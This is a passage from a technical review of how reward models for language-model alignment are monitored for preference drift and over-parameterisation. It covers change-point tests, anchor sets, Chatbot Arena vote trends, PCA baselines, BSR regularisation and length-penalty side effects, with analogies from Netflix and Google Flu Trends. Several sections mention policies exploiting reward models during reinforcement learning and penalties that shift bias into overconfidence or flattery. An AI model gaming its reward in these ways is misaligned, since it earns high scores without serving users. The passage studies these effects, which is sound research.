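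√( log(4n/δ) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 ),

where δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Suppose δ is 0.002 and the window holds 10,000 pairs with a 30% error rate. If the error rate rises to 40%, the difference reaches the threshold after about 920 new pairs. That is over four times as long as CUSUM takes, but ADWIN also detects falls in the error rate, and its window grows again when nothing is changing. In effect it chooses the length of a sliding window from the data.

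Both methods need a steady supply of new labels in time order and a reward model that doesn't change while they run. Errors can rise because preferences have drifted, the answers are unfamiliar, the paired answers are closer in quality, or the labellers are careless, and neither method distinguishes between these causes. Both also miss changes that don't affect the overall error rate, such as when a model gets worse on medical questions while the share of easy questions grows.

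### Finding the date of a change

Change-point methods look back over a whole data set and estimate when its preferences changed. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, do this for the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm considers every way of dividing the timeline into segments, fits separate scores to each segment, and chooses the division with the lowest

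total loss + γ × number of segments.

The penalty γ makes the algorithm less likely to add segments just to fit random variation. The algorithm doesn't have to try each division separately, because it can reuse the best divisions of shorter stretches to find the best division of the first 500 comparisons. A second step then adjusts each change point using the data around it.

In simulations with 10 items and a change every 500 comparisons, Li and colleagues' method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials, and its largest dating error per trial averaged about 9 comparisons. With 100 items and a change every 1,000 comparisons, that error averaged about 13. But these changes were drastic, reversing rankings or swapping large blocks of items. In basketball results from 1980 to 2016, one of the changes the method found was around 1998, when Michael Jordan retired from the Chicago Bulls.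 The Bulls went from the highest score of the 24 teams to the lowest, and their estimated chance of beating the San Antonio Spurs fell from 62% to 11%.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm is very unlikely to report a change when there is none, if γ is set correctly. The right value depends on unknown constants, so they chose it by cross-validation. Their theory also requires more data when changes are small or when some items nearly always win. If the algorithm can compare any item with any other, the required gap between changes grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

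That requirement is a serious obstacle for preference data. A basketball team plays hundreds of games, but most answers in a preference data set appear in only one pair, so the test cannot detect a change in an individual answer's score. The method suits rankings of language models better, because the same model appears in many comparisons.

*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) lets each item's score depend partly on measured features, which for answers could include length or tone. The method still gives every item its own score and needs repeated comparisons, but a developer could drop the individual scores and look only for changes in the features' weights. That would detect a change such as people losing interest in long answers, even if no answer appears twice.

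Han and Lee choose the number of change points with a formula that measures how compactly a model describes the data:

log(K + 1) + (K + 1) log T + Σ (p/2) log n_k + total loss.

K is the number of change points, T the number of comparisons, p the number of fitted values per segment and n_k the number of comparisons in segment k. The formula shows how much more data is needed to detect a change when its date is unknown. Suppose agreement falls from 70% to 65% halfway through the data, and the developer fits one agreement rate per segment. Adding a change point lowers the total loss by an average of 0.0014 per comparison, which outweighs the extra penalty only when there are at least about 4,850 comparisons on each side. With a known date, 1,370 were enough.

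### Signs of change in a reward model's scores

Tests that use labels have to wait for people to provide them. A reward model's scores are available immediately, so it would be useful if they showed when the model was unreliable. LeVine and colleagues tested whether they do on a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using summaries of English texts. They created input shift by translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

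| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Translating the answers lowered the model's accuracy more than its confidence. LeVine and colleagues found the same problem when they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced a small share of the words in the answers. Confidence fell as far as accuracy only when they changed many more words. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning of mild shifts, which are probably the most common kind in practice.

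They also tried an energy score, calculated from the rewards of the two answers:

energy = −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

The test assumes that familiar answers tend to get higher rewards and so lower energy. The score correctly ranked a shifted pair as less familiar than an ordinary one 63% of the time for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% when both were translated, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for judging single pairs, but a developer can average the score over many. If energy is roughly normally distributed, about 70 pairs from each period would be enough to detect the translated prompts with 80% power.

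The test needs no labels, but it detects only input shift, which is not always harmful. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn higher rewards, so energy will fall during training whether the answers are improving or exploiting the reward model. Energy values are comparable only if they come from the same frozen reward model, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary.

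The reward model in this study is small and old, and a newer multilingual one might cope better with translation. A later paper, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), looks at much smaller changes than translation. It defines instability as a reward model reversing its ranking when the answers are reworded without changing their substance or which one people prefer. A reward model with this weakness could make more errors on a new language model's answers just because of their phrasing, and a developer monitoring the errors could mistake the increase for drift.

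### Comparing trained reward models

Some label changes, such as the 10% swap in Wu's experiments, barely affect accuracy. Wu checked whether statistical tests could still distinguish the affected models from clean ones.

McNemar's test compares two models on the same pairs and counts only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It works better than comparing accuracies because it ignores the pairs on which the models agree. With 10% of labels swapped, it detected a difference in 64% of comparisons, and with 20% or more swapped it always did. At 10%, roughly 77 more test pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. The same fall in accuracy would have been only about 1.2 standard deviations if the models had been tested on separate samples.

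Wu also used a test from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi et al., 2020). It checks whether two groups of comparisons follow the same preferences and assumes almost nothing about what those preferences look like. Wu trained five models on each version of the data, so that each group had several rankings of every test pair. The test detected the swaps at every level, including 10% (p < 0.01).

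Wu points out that these tests require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and that developers rarely have either. Training five small models is affordable, but training five large ones just to check the labels may not be. A developer looking for drift could use a model trained on an earlier period as the reference. A difference would then show that the models learned different things from the two periods, though input shift could cause that as easily as preference drift. With only one model per period, the difference could also come from randomness in training.

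### Separating the causes

A developer can find out why an alarm sounded by having people relabel old pairs, as in the January and June example. An anchor set is a fixed collection of such pairs that people relabel at regular intervals, so input shift can't affect the result.

Relabelling the same pairs also takes fewer labels than comparing two separate samples. Suppose the share of people who prefer the longer answer falls from 50% to 45%. Detecting this with separate samples takes about 1,560 pairs in each period. An anchor set needs only about 625 pairs if 20% of its labels change between rounds and most of those changes cancel out.

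Some raters should also be kept from one round to the next. If returning raters give the same labels as before and new ones don't, the change probably comes from rater turnover. Finally, the developer can send a fixed set of old prompts to the newest language model and have people compare its answers. If the reward model makes more errors on these comparisons than it did before, new prompts can't be the cause.

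| Anchor labels from returning raters | Anchor labels from new raters | Errors on old prompts with new answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Higher | Changed preferences or instructions |
| Same | Different | Higher | New raters |
| Same | Same | Higher | New kinds of answer |
| Same | Same | Unchanged | New prompts |

Real results will often mix these. Relabelling under both sets of instructions separates the two causes in the first row. The anchor pairs have to stay out of the training data, and they will eventually need replacing. As language models improve, both answers in an old pair may come to seem so poor that raters stop choosing carefully, which would look like drift.

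Chen and colleagues did something similar with public votes and provide the best evidence so far that people's judgements of language models change. On Chatbot Arena, voters can choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues selected 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month.

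They then tested the other explanations. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points. The trend was 1.90 points among voters who returned over at least a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain it. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The models also gave new answers to each prompt, although the models themselves stayed the same.

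The relative judgements changed much less. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model had no trend, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way for the change over more than seven months. The share had fallen by up to 9 points in 2023, but there were far fewer votes then. If people reject both answers when neither is good enough, a rising standard would produce this pattern, with more rejections but no change in which answer is better.

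The stable ranking is reassuring for reward models that learn from preference pairs, since only the order of the two answers matters. Data built from thumbs-up clicks or ratings of single answers is more worrying, because a "good" from 2023 may mean something different from a "good" in 2024. The stable ranking also doesn't rule out changes in taste. If voters became less fond of long answers, some strong models would lose votes and others would gain them, and the average might not move.

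Chen and colleagues found that fixed reference pairs can correct for the change in voters' standards. For each of 18 models, they used pairs that didn't include that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the change was similar across models, so it would be less useful if tastes changed for only some kinds of answer.

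## Tests for problems of dimension

Tests for change over time can't show whether a reward model has a suitable number of dimensions. The model may use more features than the comparisons can reliably estimate weights for, so that some weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Or it may give each answer a single score when people's preferences vary in several independent ways. Suppose half of all users want more detail and half want less, equally strongly. The average weight on detail is then zero, so a single score ignores detail even though every user cares about it. More comparisons of the same kind help only with the first problem.

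### How noise can look like structure

The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, called the hidden state, by a list of weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state has 4,096 features. The reward margin for a preference pair depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction is a weighted mix of features, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it.

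Suppose the 4,096 features are pure noise, independent of one another and each with a variance of 1. Every direction then has a true variance of 1, but the values measured in a sample spread out. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives their approximate range for d features and n pairs:

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

With 10,000 pairs, √(4,096 / 10,000) is 0.64, so the eigenvalues run from 0.36² to 1.64², or about 0.13 to 2.69. The data appear to vary about 21 times as much in one direction as in another, even though the true variance is the same in both.

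| Pairs | Eigenvalues from noise alone | Smallest true variance that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 to 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 1.64 |
| 160,800 (the size of HH-RLHF) | 0.71 to 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 550,000 | 0.83 to 1.18 | 1.09 |

The last column is 1 + √(d/n). A real direction with less variance than this doesn't produce an eigenvalue above the noise range, so PCA can't find it.

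In a least-squares fit, the variance of the estimated weight along a direction is inversely proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so it is 21 times as large at an eigenvalue of 0.13 as at 2.69. With 2,000 pairs, more than half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the data contain no information about the weights in those directions. This is why the number of features d appears in the error bounds for robust DPO and similar methods.

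### Why real features need a shuffled baseline

The range from 0.13 to 2.69 is a poor standard for judging real reward models because their features are correlated and have unequal variances. In one informal audit of ArmoRM, 50 directions held 80% of the variance in the hidden states of 1,600 answers. On average, each of those directions had about 65 times the variance of the average direction. They would pass the noise test easily, but they might reflect the topic or language of the answers rather than preferences.

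A developer can build a more suitable baseline from the real data by shuffling each feature's values among the pairs separately. This keeps each feature's variance but breaks its correlation with the others. Eigenvalues well above those of the shuffled data indicate that the features are correlated by more than chance.

To test whether the features predict preferences, the developer keeps the features unchanged and randomly swaps which answer in each pair is labeled as preferred. The shuffled data have the same correlations among features as the original but no information about what people like. Training on the shuffled data shows how well the model can appear to do by fitting noise.

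High training accuracy is no evidence that the features matter, because a model with many features can fit random labels. A least-squares fit to 10,000 random labels with 4,096 independent features gets about 80% of the training labels right, but only 50% of new ones. With fewer than about 8,200 pairs, twice the number of features, some set of weights can usually fit every random label.

The run with shuffled labels has to use the same training procedure as the real one. Afsharrad and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model barely fitted random labels after five passes through the data, so a large network doesn't necessarily memorize everything it could. Refitting only the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, but it doesn't detect memorization in the earlier layers.

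Shuffling also gives a baseline for picking the best of many directions. If a developer tests 100 unrelated random directions on 85 pairs, the best will get about 64% right by luck, so a direction chosen this way has to beat 64% rather than 50%.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows accuracy on held-out pairs for models trained on increasing amounts of data. Suppose every label is correct and preferences depend on a weighted sum of d independent features. The developer estimates the weights by averaging the feature differences between preferred and rejected answers. If the features are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected accuracy on new pairs is approximately

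1 − arctan(√(πd / 2n)) / π,

with the angle in radians.

| Training pairs | Accuracy with 4,096 features | Accuracy with 34 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 68% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 98% |
| 40,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 160,000 | 94% | 99% |

With 4,096 features, the curve is still rising at 160,000 pairs, which suggests that the model needs more data or fewer features. BNRM, the reward model with a few non-negative factors, uses fewer features.

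A curve that levels off at a low accuracy is harder to interpret. The labels may be too noisy for any model to predict, or a single score may be averaging over people who want different things. Repeated labels from the same people help distinguish these explanations. If each person is consistent but people disagree with one another, the model probably needs information about whose preferences it is predicting.

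### Effective rank and over-optimization

Correlated features carry overlapping information, so 4,096 features can behave like far fewer. Effective rank estimates how many. It starts from the singular values of the table of hidden states, which measure the table's spread in each direction. Dividing each singular value by their total gives a share s, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ s log s).

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6, because one direction dominates. The pure noise described above would have an effective rank of over 3,800.

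Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the hidden states of whole answers had an effective rank of only 23 to 34 in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The differences between the hidden states of paired answers, which determine the margin, could have a higher or lower effective rank because they leave out whatever the two answers share.

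Hong and colleagues studied why reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. A reward model's score is the product of the weight vector's length, the hidden state's length (its norm) and the cosine of the angle between them. In their experiments, the weight vector's length stayed close to 1 throughout training. Training widened the score gap between preferred and rejected answers largely by pushing their hidden states further apart, and the norms became more spread out. On unseen prompts and answers, the norms fell in a different range from those in training, which they regard as the main source of over-optimization.

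To limit the spread, they add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × (average score of all answers in the batch)².

They call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, or BSR. The formula's gradient depends on the batch average and is the same for every answer, so scores of +10 and −10 cancel out and incur no penalty. This contradicts their argument that BSR restrains extreme scores because its gradient grows with each answer's own score. The formula does restrain the overall level of the scores and how much that level varies from prompt to prompt, neither of which the Bradley-Terry loss constrains. BSR may still reduce the spread of the norms, as their measurements indicate, but probably not for the reason they give.

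The main experiments used 51,200 training examples, with ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They tested reward models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with answers from familiar and unfamiliar language models. For an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar prompts, switching to unfamiliar answer sources cut the rank correlation with ArmoRM from 0.705 to 0.587, which is equivalent to ranking 79% of pairs in the same order as ArmoRM instead of 85%. Reward models trained with BSR agreed best with ArmoRM in all four conditions.

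They also compared two 8-billion-parameter models trained on a public preference data set, using RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward models, as the unfamiliar data.

| Measure | Ordinary model | With BSR |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank on training data | 23.3 | 33.5 |
| Effective rank on RM-Bench | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy on hard pairs | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy on normal pairs | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on easy pairs | 88.4% | 81.9% |
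| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The accuracy figures are for the strongest penalty they tried. Hong and colleagues interpret the rise in the ordinary model's effective rank as a sign of overfitting, because the model represents the training data in fewer dimensions than it uses for new data. This rise is a useful warning sign because measuring it requires no new labels. However, the ordinary model was another team's published checkpoint, so training differences other than BSR could have contributed to the gap.

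BSR improved accuracy on hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, but reduced it on easy ones. That may be a good trade, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained language model. They trained a small Qwen model against each reward model. With BSR, the Qwen model's answers were 39% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts for length, rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. The "7% increase" in their abstract is this 0.6-point gain relative to the original 8.4%.

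### Splitting one score into several

If people's preferences vary in several ways, a developer can use ordinary preference pairs to look for them. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on the embedding differences between preferred and rejected answers in 550,000 pairs. They turned each resulting direction into a separate score, or head, and called the result a decomposed reward model. It represents a new user's preferences as a weighted combination of heads, and a few of that user's labels are enough to set the weights.

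Different heads did well on different qualities. With features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the best head for humour ranked 96% of the relevant pairs correctly, compared with 69% for a conventionally trained single head. Each test had only slightly more than 80 pairs and the researchers picked the best of 100 heads, so luck alone could produce a score of about 64%, but not 96%.

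The method learns less from the original labels than it seems to. Swapping a label reverses the sign of the difference between the two answers' features, but the signs cancel when PCA multiplies the difference by itself. The labels affect PCA's directions only through the average difference, which Luo and colleagues subtract first. PCA therefore finds how answers differ, whether or not people care about those differences. Most of the information about preferences comes from the reward model that supplied the features and from the new user's labels.

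The comparison with random heads fits this explanation. The table shows average accuracy on five kinds of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour. All the methods except the single head received five labelled pairs for each kind.

| Heads | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% |
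| 100 PCA heads | 90.0% | 93.1% |

On the Gemma model, the better set of random heads achieved over two thirds of the improvement. PCA still performed better on both models, so its directions are useful. But much of the gain comes from having many heads and a few relevant labels.

### A short list of reasons

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a short list of reasons in plain language, rather than PCA directions, which have no names. They showed 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and asked it why the voter might have preferred the winning answer. It produced 4,469 distinct labels, which they grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48%, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

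They then asked 50 people to explain other voters' choices by selecting from a list of possible reasons. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but not that they caused the votes. The participants hadn't made the choices themselves, and Wu's experiment showed that people readily justify choices they never made.

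The categories reveal differences that a single score can hide. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but GPT-3.5 ranked first on comparisons where conciseness mattered. The mix of reasons also varied by topic, with accuracy mattering more in computer science and humour more in the arts. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also compares language-model answers using a short list of 15 dimensions, which a language model proposed.

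### How much a few dimensions explain

The available figures suggest that a few dozen dimensions cover a lot, but they measure different things.

| Evidence | Number of dimensions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's hidden states | 50 directions | 80% of the variance between answers |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 21 categories | Over 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 labels |
| Luo and colleagues | 100 heads | Little further gain in accuracy from more heads |

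The 89% counts labels that fit into the 21 categories, and the 80% describes how answers differ. None of the figures above measures the share of variation in human preferences. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance affects the scores just as much if its weight is ten times as large. Dropping the low-variance directions could therefore hide a small difference that people care about a lot, such as a wrong number in an otherwise good answer.

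A more direct test would fit preferences using the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 directions and compare how accurately each fit predicts new people's labels. Luo and colleagues come closest, but they tested a handful of benchmark categories rather than a broad sample of people.

### An audit of 19 labelled scores

ArmoRM starts with 19 named scores, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. The informal audit mentioned earlier, which was not peer reviewed, tested whether each score predicted people's choices on its own. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability score counted as valid, and the helpfulness score agreed with people 43% of the time.

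The audit describes this as one score in 19 predicting human judgement above chance, which overstates the failure. A score counted as valid only if it ranked at least 65% of pairs correctly. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators only 63% of the time, so they would have failed too. Another of ArmoRM's scores ranked 61% of pairs correctly, which is more than six standard errors above chance with 800 pairs.

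The results were very different on other data. By the same standard, 17 of the 19 scores were valid on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2. The audit also used HelpSteer2 pairs in which one quality differed a lot and the others hardly at all. The verbosity score ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, compared with 39% on HH-RLHF. The score apparently does measure verbosity, but the people who labelled those HH-RLHF pairs tended to choose the less verbose answer.

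The 19 scores also aren't independent of one another. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the audit sorted the full set into roughly five groups. A developer who raises the weight on one score in a group will also reward what the others measure.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Correlated features make it risky to fix a reward model one bias at a time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They used four random seeds at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

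| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, so training pushed the model toward confidence instead of length. Runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that higher confidence lowered accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may have reduced accuracy in some other way.

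A small example shows how the pressure can move. Suppose the reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, and both features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's answers. With the KL penalty weight β set to 1, reinforcement learning shifts average confidence by

weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in confidence, both weights 1 | Shift after removing the length weight |
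|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, the reward for length had been limiting confidence, and removing that reward doubles the shift. The weight on confidence is the same in every row, but the correlation between length and confidence in the policy's own answers differs. A benchmark of other models' answers doesn't measure that correlation.

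Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which every score on a fixed benchmark is identical, even if the benchmark includes each answer's true quality. The same correction works without side effects in one model, works with a side effect in another, shifts the bias in a third and removes something useful in the fourth. They therefore recommend testing a correction on answers produced by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, using at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery each time.

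None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out a shifted bias. They also retested one correction that had seemed to work. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had been for longer or shorter answers.

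A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant increase in flattery in their own training runs.

### Finding unstable features with sparse autoencoders

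Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used to describe preferences, to look for features that make a reward model unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* changed answers until a reward model reversed its ranking. In one test, GPT-4o reworded the phrases that most affected the score. Another test gave the preferred answer a warning that it might be harmful and the rejected answer a claim that it was safe.

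A small classifier was then trained to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. For reworded HH-RLHF answers and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy was 95% with the autoencoder's features and 51% with the raw hidden states. For the added phrases, accuracy was 94% and 69%. The autoencoder processes each token before the features are averaged, which may preserve brief signals that disappear when the raw states are averaged. The classifier could also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing style, which would make it less useful for detecting other kinds of rewording.

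The problem was easier to detect than to fix. A learned correction to the scores restored the right ranking for 81% of the pairs with added phrases but only 21% of the reworded ones. Directly suppressing the suspicious features fixed 30% of the reworded pairs but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87% to 81%.

These tests look for altered inputs at a single point in time, not changes in preferences over time. They could still help explain an alarm from a drift test. If unstable features were unusually active in the new answers, that would suggest the wording of the answers caused the alarm, rather than a change in taste. However, the classifier has to be trained on examples of altered pairs, and it may miss kinds of alteration it hasn't seen.

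### When preferences change in only a few directions

If preferences change along only a few directions, a developer may need far fewer new labels than were needed to train the original reward model. For example, a new rule against padding might change only the weights on length and repetition. The developer could then re-estimate those two weights and keep the rest.

According to the learning-curve formula, a model trained on 500 correctly labelled pairs would rank 59% of new pairs correctly if it had to learn weights for 4,096 features, and 96% if it had to learn weights for only five.

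This is an inference from the statistics, and no published study appears to have tested it on preferences that changed over time. The closest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who got a gain from five labelled pairs per category. But their categories were different tastes at a single point in time, and the researchers knew which category each pair belonged to.

The saving also depends on knowing which directions changed. Directions chosen from old data may miss a feature that only newer models produce, such as ending every answer with a question. Keeping only a few directions would also fail if the change were spread thinly over many, just as predictors of financial returns can be weak individually but useful together. A developer could check by fitting the new labels twice, once with a few adjustable weights and once with many, and comparing the two fits on further new labels.

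A developer with a small labelling budget could spend it well on pairs that differ mainly in one quality, like those in the ArmoRM audit. Asking people to compare a short and a long version of the same answer reveals much more about their current taste for length than asking them to compare a random pair. After changing the weight on length, the developer still needs to test how the updated model affects newly generated answers, because correcting an outdated preference for length could increase overconfidence, as a length penalty can.

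## Ratings, disease tracking and neural networks trained on changing data

Few preference data sets follow the same people for long, so most of what researchers know about learning from changing data comes from other fields. Netflix published six years of dated film ratings. Google tried to track flu through web searches while it kept changing its search engine. Machine-learning researchers have measured how early training data affects what a network can learn later.

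### The jump in Netflix ratings

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied over 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about half a million Netflix customers. The ratings run from one to five stars and date from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations:

- Netflix got better at matching people with films. Its recommendations drove 60% of rentals, so better ones would change which films people watched and rated.
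- Customers started rating more generously, perhaps because Netflix changed the wording attached to the stars. Five stars might once have meant "superb movie" and later "loved it".
- Most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers may have been less demanding.

In the terms used for preference pairs, these explanations are an input shift, a change in instructions and a change of labellers. Koren ruled out new customers as the cause, because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also began giving higher ratings in early 2004. To test the other two explanations, he split each predicted rating into a part that depends on how well the film suits the customer and a part that reflects general tendencies. From early 2004 the first part rose steadily, while the second jumped once. Netflix therefore seems to have improved its matching at about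 the same time as something else raised ratings generally. Koren could not identify this other cause, and the change of wording is only a guess.

The same split helped explain why older films get higher ratings. Among films that customers had been rating for at least 1,500 days, the general part did not rise with age, but the match between customer and film kept improving. Koren concludes that this is because people choose old films more carefully, not because the films are better. Thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot could rise for a similar reason if users learn which tasks it does well and stop asking for the others.

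### A model with changing biases and tastes

Koren started from a standard model without dates:

predicted rating = μ + b(film) + b(customer) + q · p.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and the two b terms are the biases of the film and the customer. In his example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical customer gives 0.3 less than the average person, so the prediction is 3.9 before accounting for the customer's taste. The list q describes the film's qualities, and p describes how much the customer likes each of them. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives q · p. The model learns both lists from the ratings.

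Koren then let both biases and the customer's tastes depend on the date t:

predicted rating at t = μ + b(film, t) + b(customer, t) + q · p(t).

Each film has a separate adjustment for every period of about ten weeks. A customer's bias combines a fixed value, a gradual trend and an adjustment for each day. The daily adjustment is there because one person's ratings on a given day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps due to mood or someone else in the household using the account. Each entry of p(t) has the same three parts. The film's qualities q stay fixed because the film doesn't change.

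The table shows how each addition improved a version of the model that leaves out tastes. Errors are root mean squared errors, in stars, on ratings that each customer gave after those in the training data.

| Model without tastes | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed biases | 0.9799 |
| Film biases change | 0.9771 |
| Customer biases also change gradually | 0.9731 |
| Daily adjustments added | 0.9605 |
| Customers' use of the rating scale also changes | 0.9555 |

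With tastes included and 200 entries in each list, the error fell from 0.8911 for the best static model to 0.8799 for the version with dates. The drop is only 1.3%, but all the serious models had similar scores, and Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514. A model with dates and ten entries per list (0.8971) beat a basic static model with 200 (0.9009). Charles Elkan, a judge of the competition for which Netflix released the data, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to model these changes well.

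Less of this gain would carry over to preference pairs. If a customer compares films A and B at the same moment, the average and the customer's bias cancel:

margin = b(A, t) − b(B, t) + (q(A) − q(B)) · p(t).

Changing film biases account for 0.0028 of the 0.0244 improvement in the table. Nearly all the rest comes from changes in how customers use the scale, which can alter the size of a margin but would not normally reverse it. Koren doesn't report how much of the full model's gain comes from changing tastes, which is the part a reward model would need.

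The daily adjustments matter to a developer who builds preference pairs from separate ratings. A person who gives answer A four stars on a generous day and answer B three stars on a strict day may like both equally.

### Why Koren kept the old ratings

Koren also tried giving older ratings exponentially less weight, as NS-DPO does with preference pairs. The predictions improved as he reduced this discounting and were best without it, even though customers' tastes and use of the rating scale had clearly changed.

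His explanation is that an old rating contains information about films as well as about the customer. If someone gave two films five stars in the same week in 2001, the films probably appeal to the same taste, even if that person no longer has it. Discounting old ratings loses this information about the films along with the outdated information about the customer.

Another of Koren's models makes this separation explicit. It predicts a rating from the same customer's ratings of related films, and the influence of an earlier rating shrinks by a factor of

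e^(−β × time between the two ratings),

where the model learns a separate β for each customer. An old rating therefore says little about what a fickle customer wants today. But the model still tries to predict every past rating equally well, so old ratings count fully when it learns which films are related. This reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

A reward model could use old labels in the same way if only a few of its weights change, such as the weight on length. Discounting old labels enough to cut the effective sample to a tenth makes the estimate of every weight about 3.2 times less precise. A model that lets only the weight on length change would still use every label to estimate the other weights.

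Koren's data differed greatly from that of Son and colleagues. Netflix customers gave an average of about 200 ratings each, so heavily discounting old ratings leaves little evidence about any one person, and many of their old preferences persisted. In the NS-DPO experiments, thousands of pairs shared a single preference rule, and most of the old labels could be wrong. Discounting seems most useful when a change has reversed many labels and the developer can't tell which ones.

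Koren's model also needs data that developers often lack. The films in its data had over 5,000 ratings each on average, enough to track their popularity over time, whereas most answers in preference data appear in only one pair. The model needs many dated judgements from each person too, but PRISM has only about 41 pairs per participant.

Even the Netflix data Koren used don't show customers changing their minds about a film, because they include only each customer's latest rating of it.

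### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends estimated how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness, based on how often people searched for certain terms. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrive about two weeks late, so a good estimate from searches would have been useful. Google chose the terms from some 50 million candidates by finding those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points.

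With 50 million candidate terms, some will match by luck. How closely they match depends on the number of independent data points. The table gives the approximate correlation of the best term if all the terms were random.

| Independent data points | Best correlation from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
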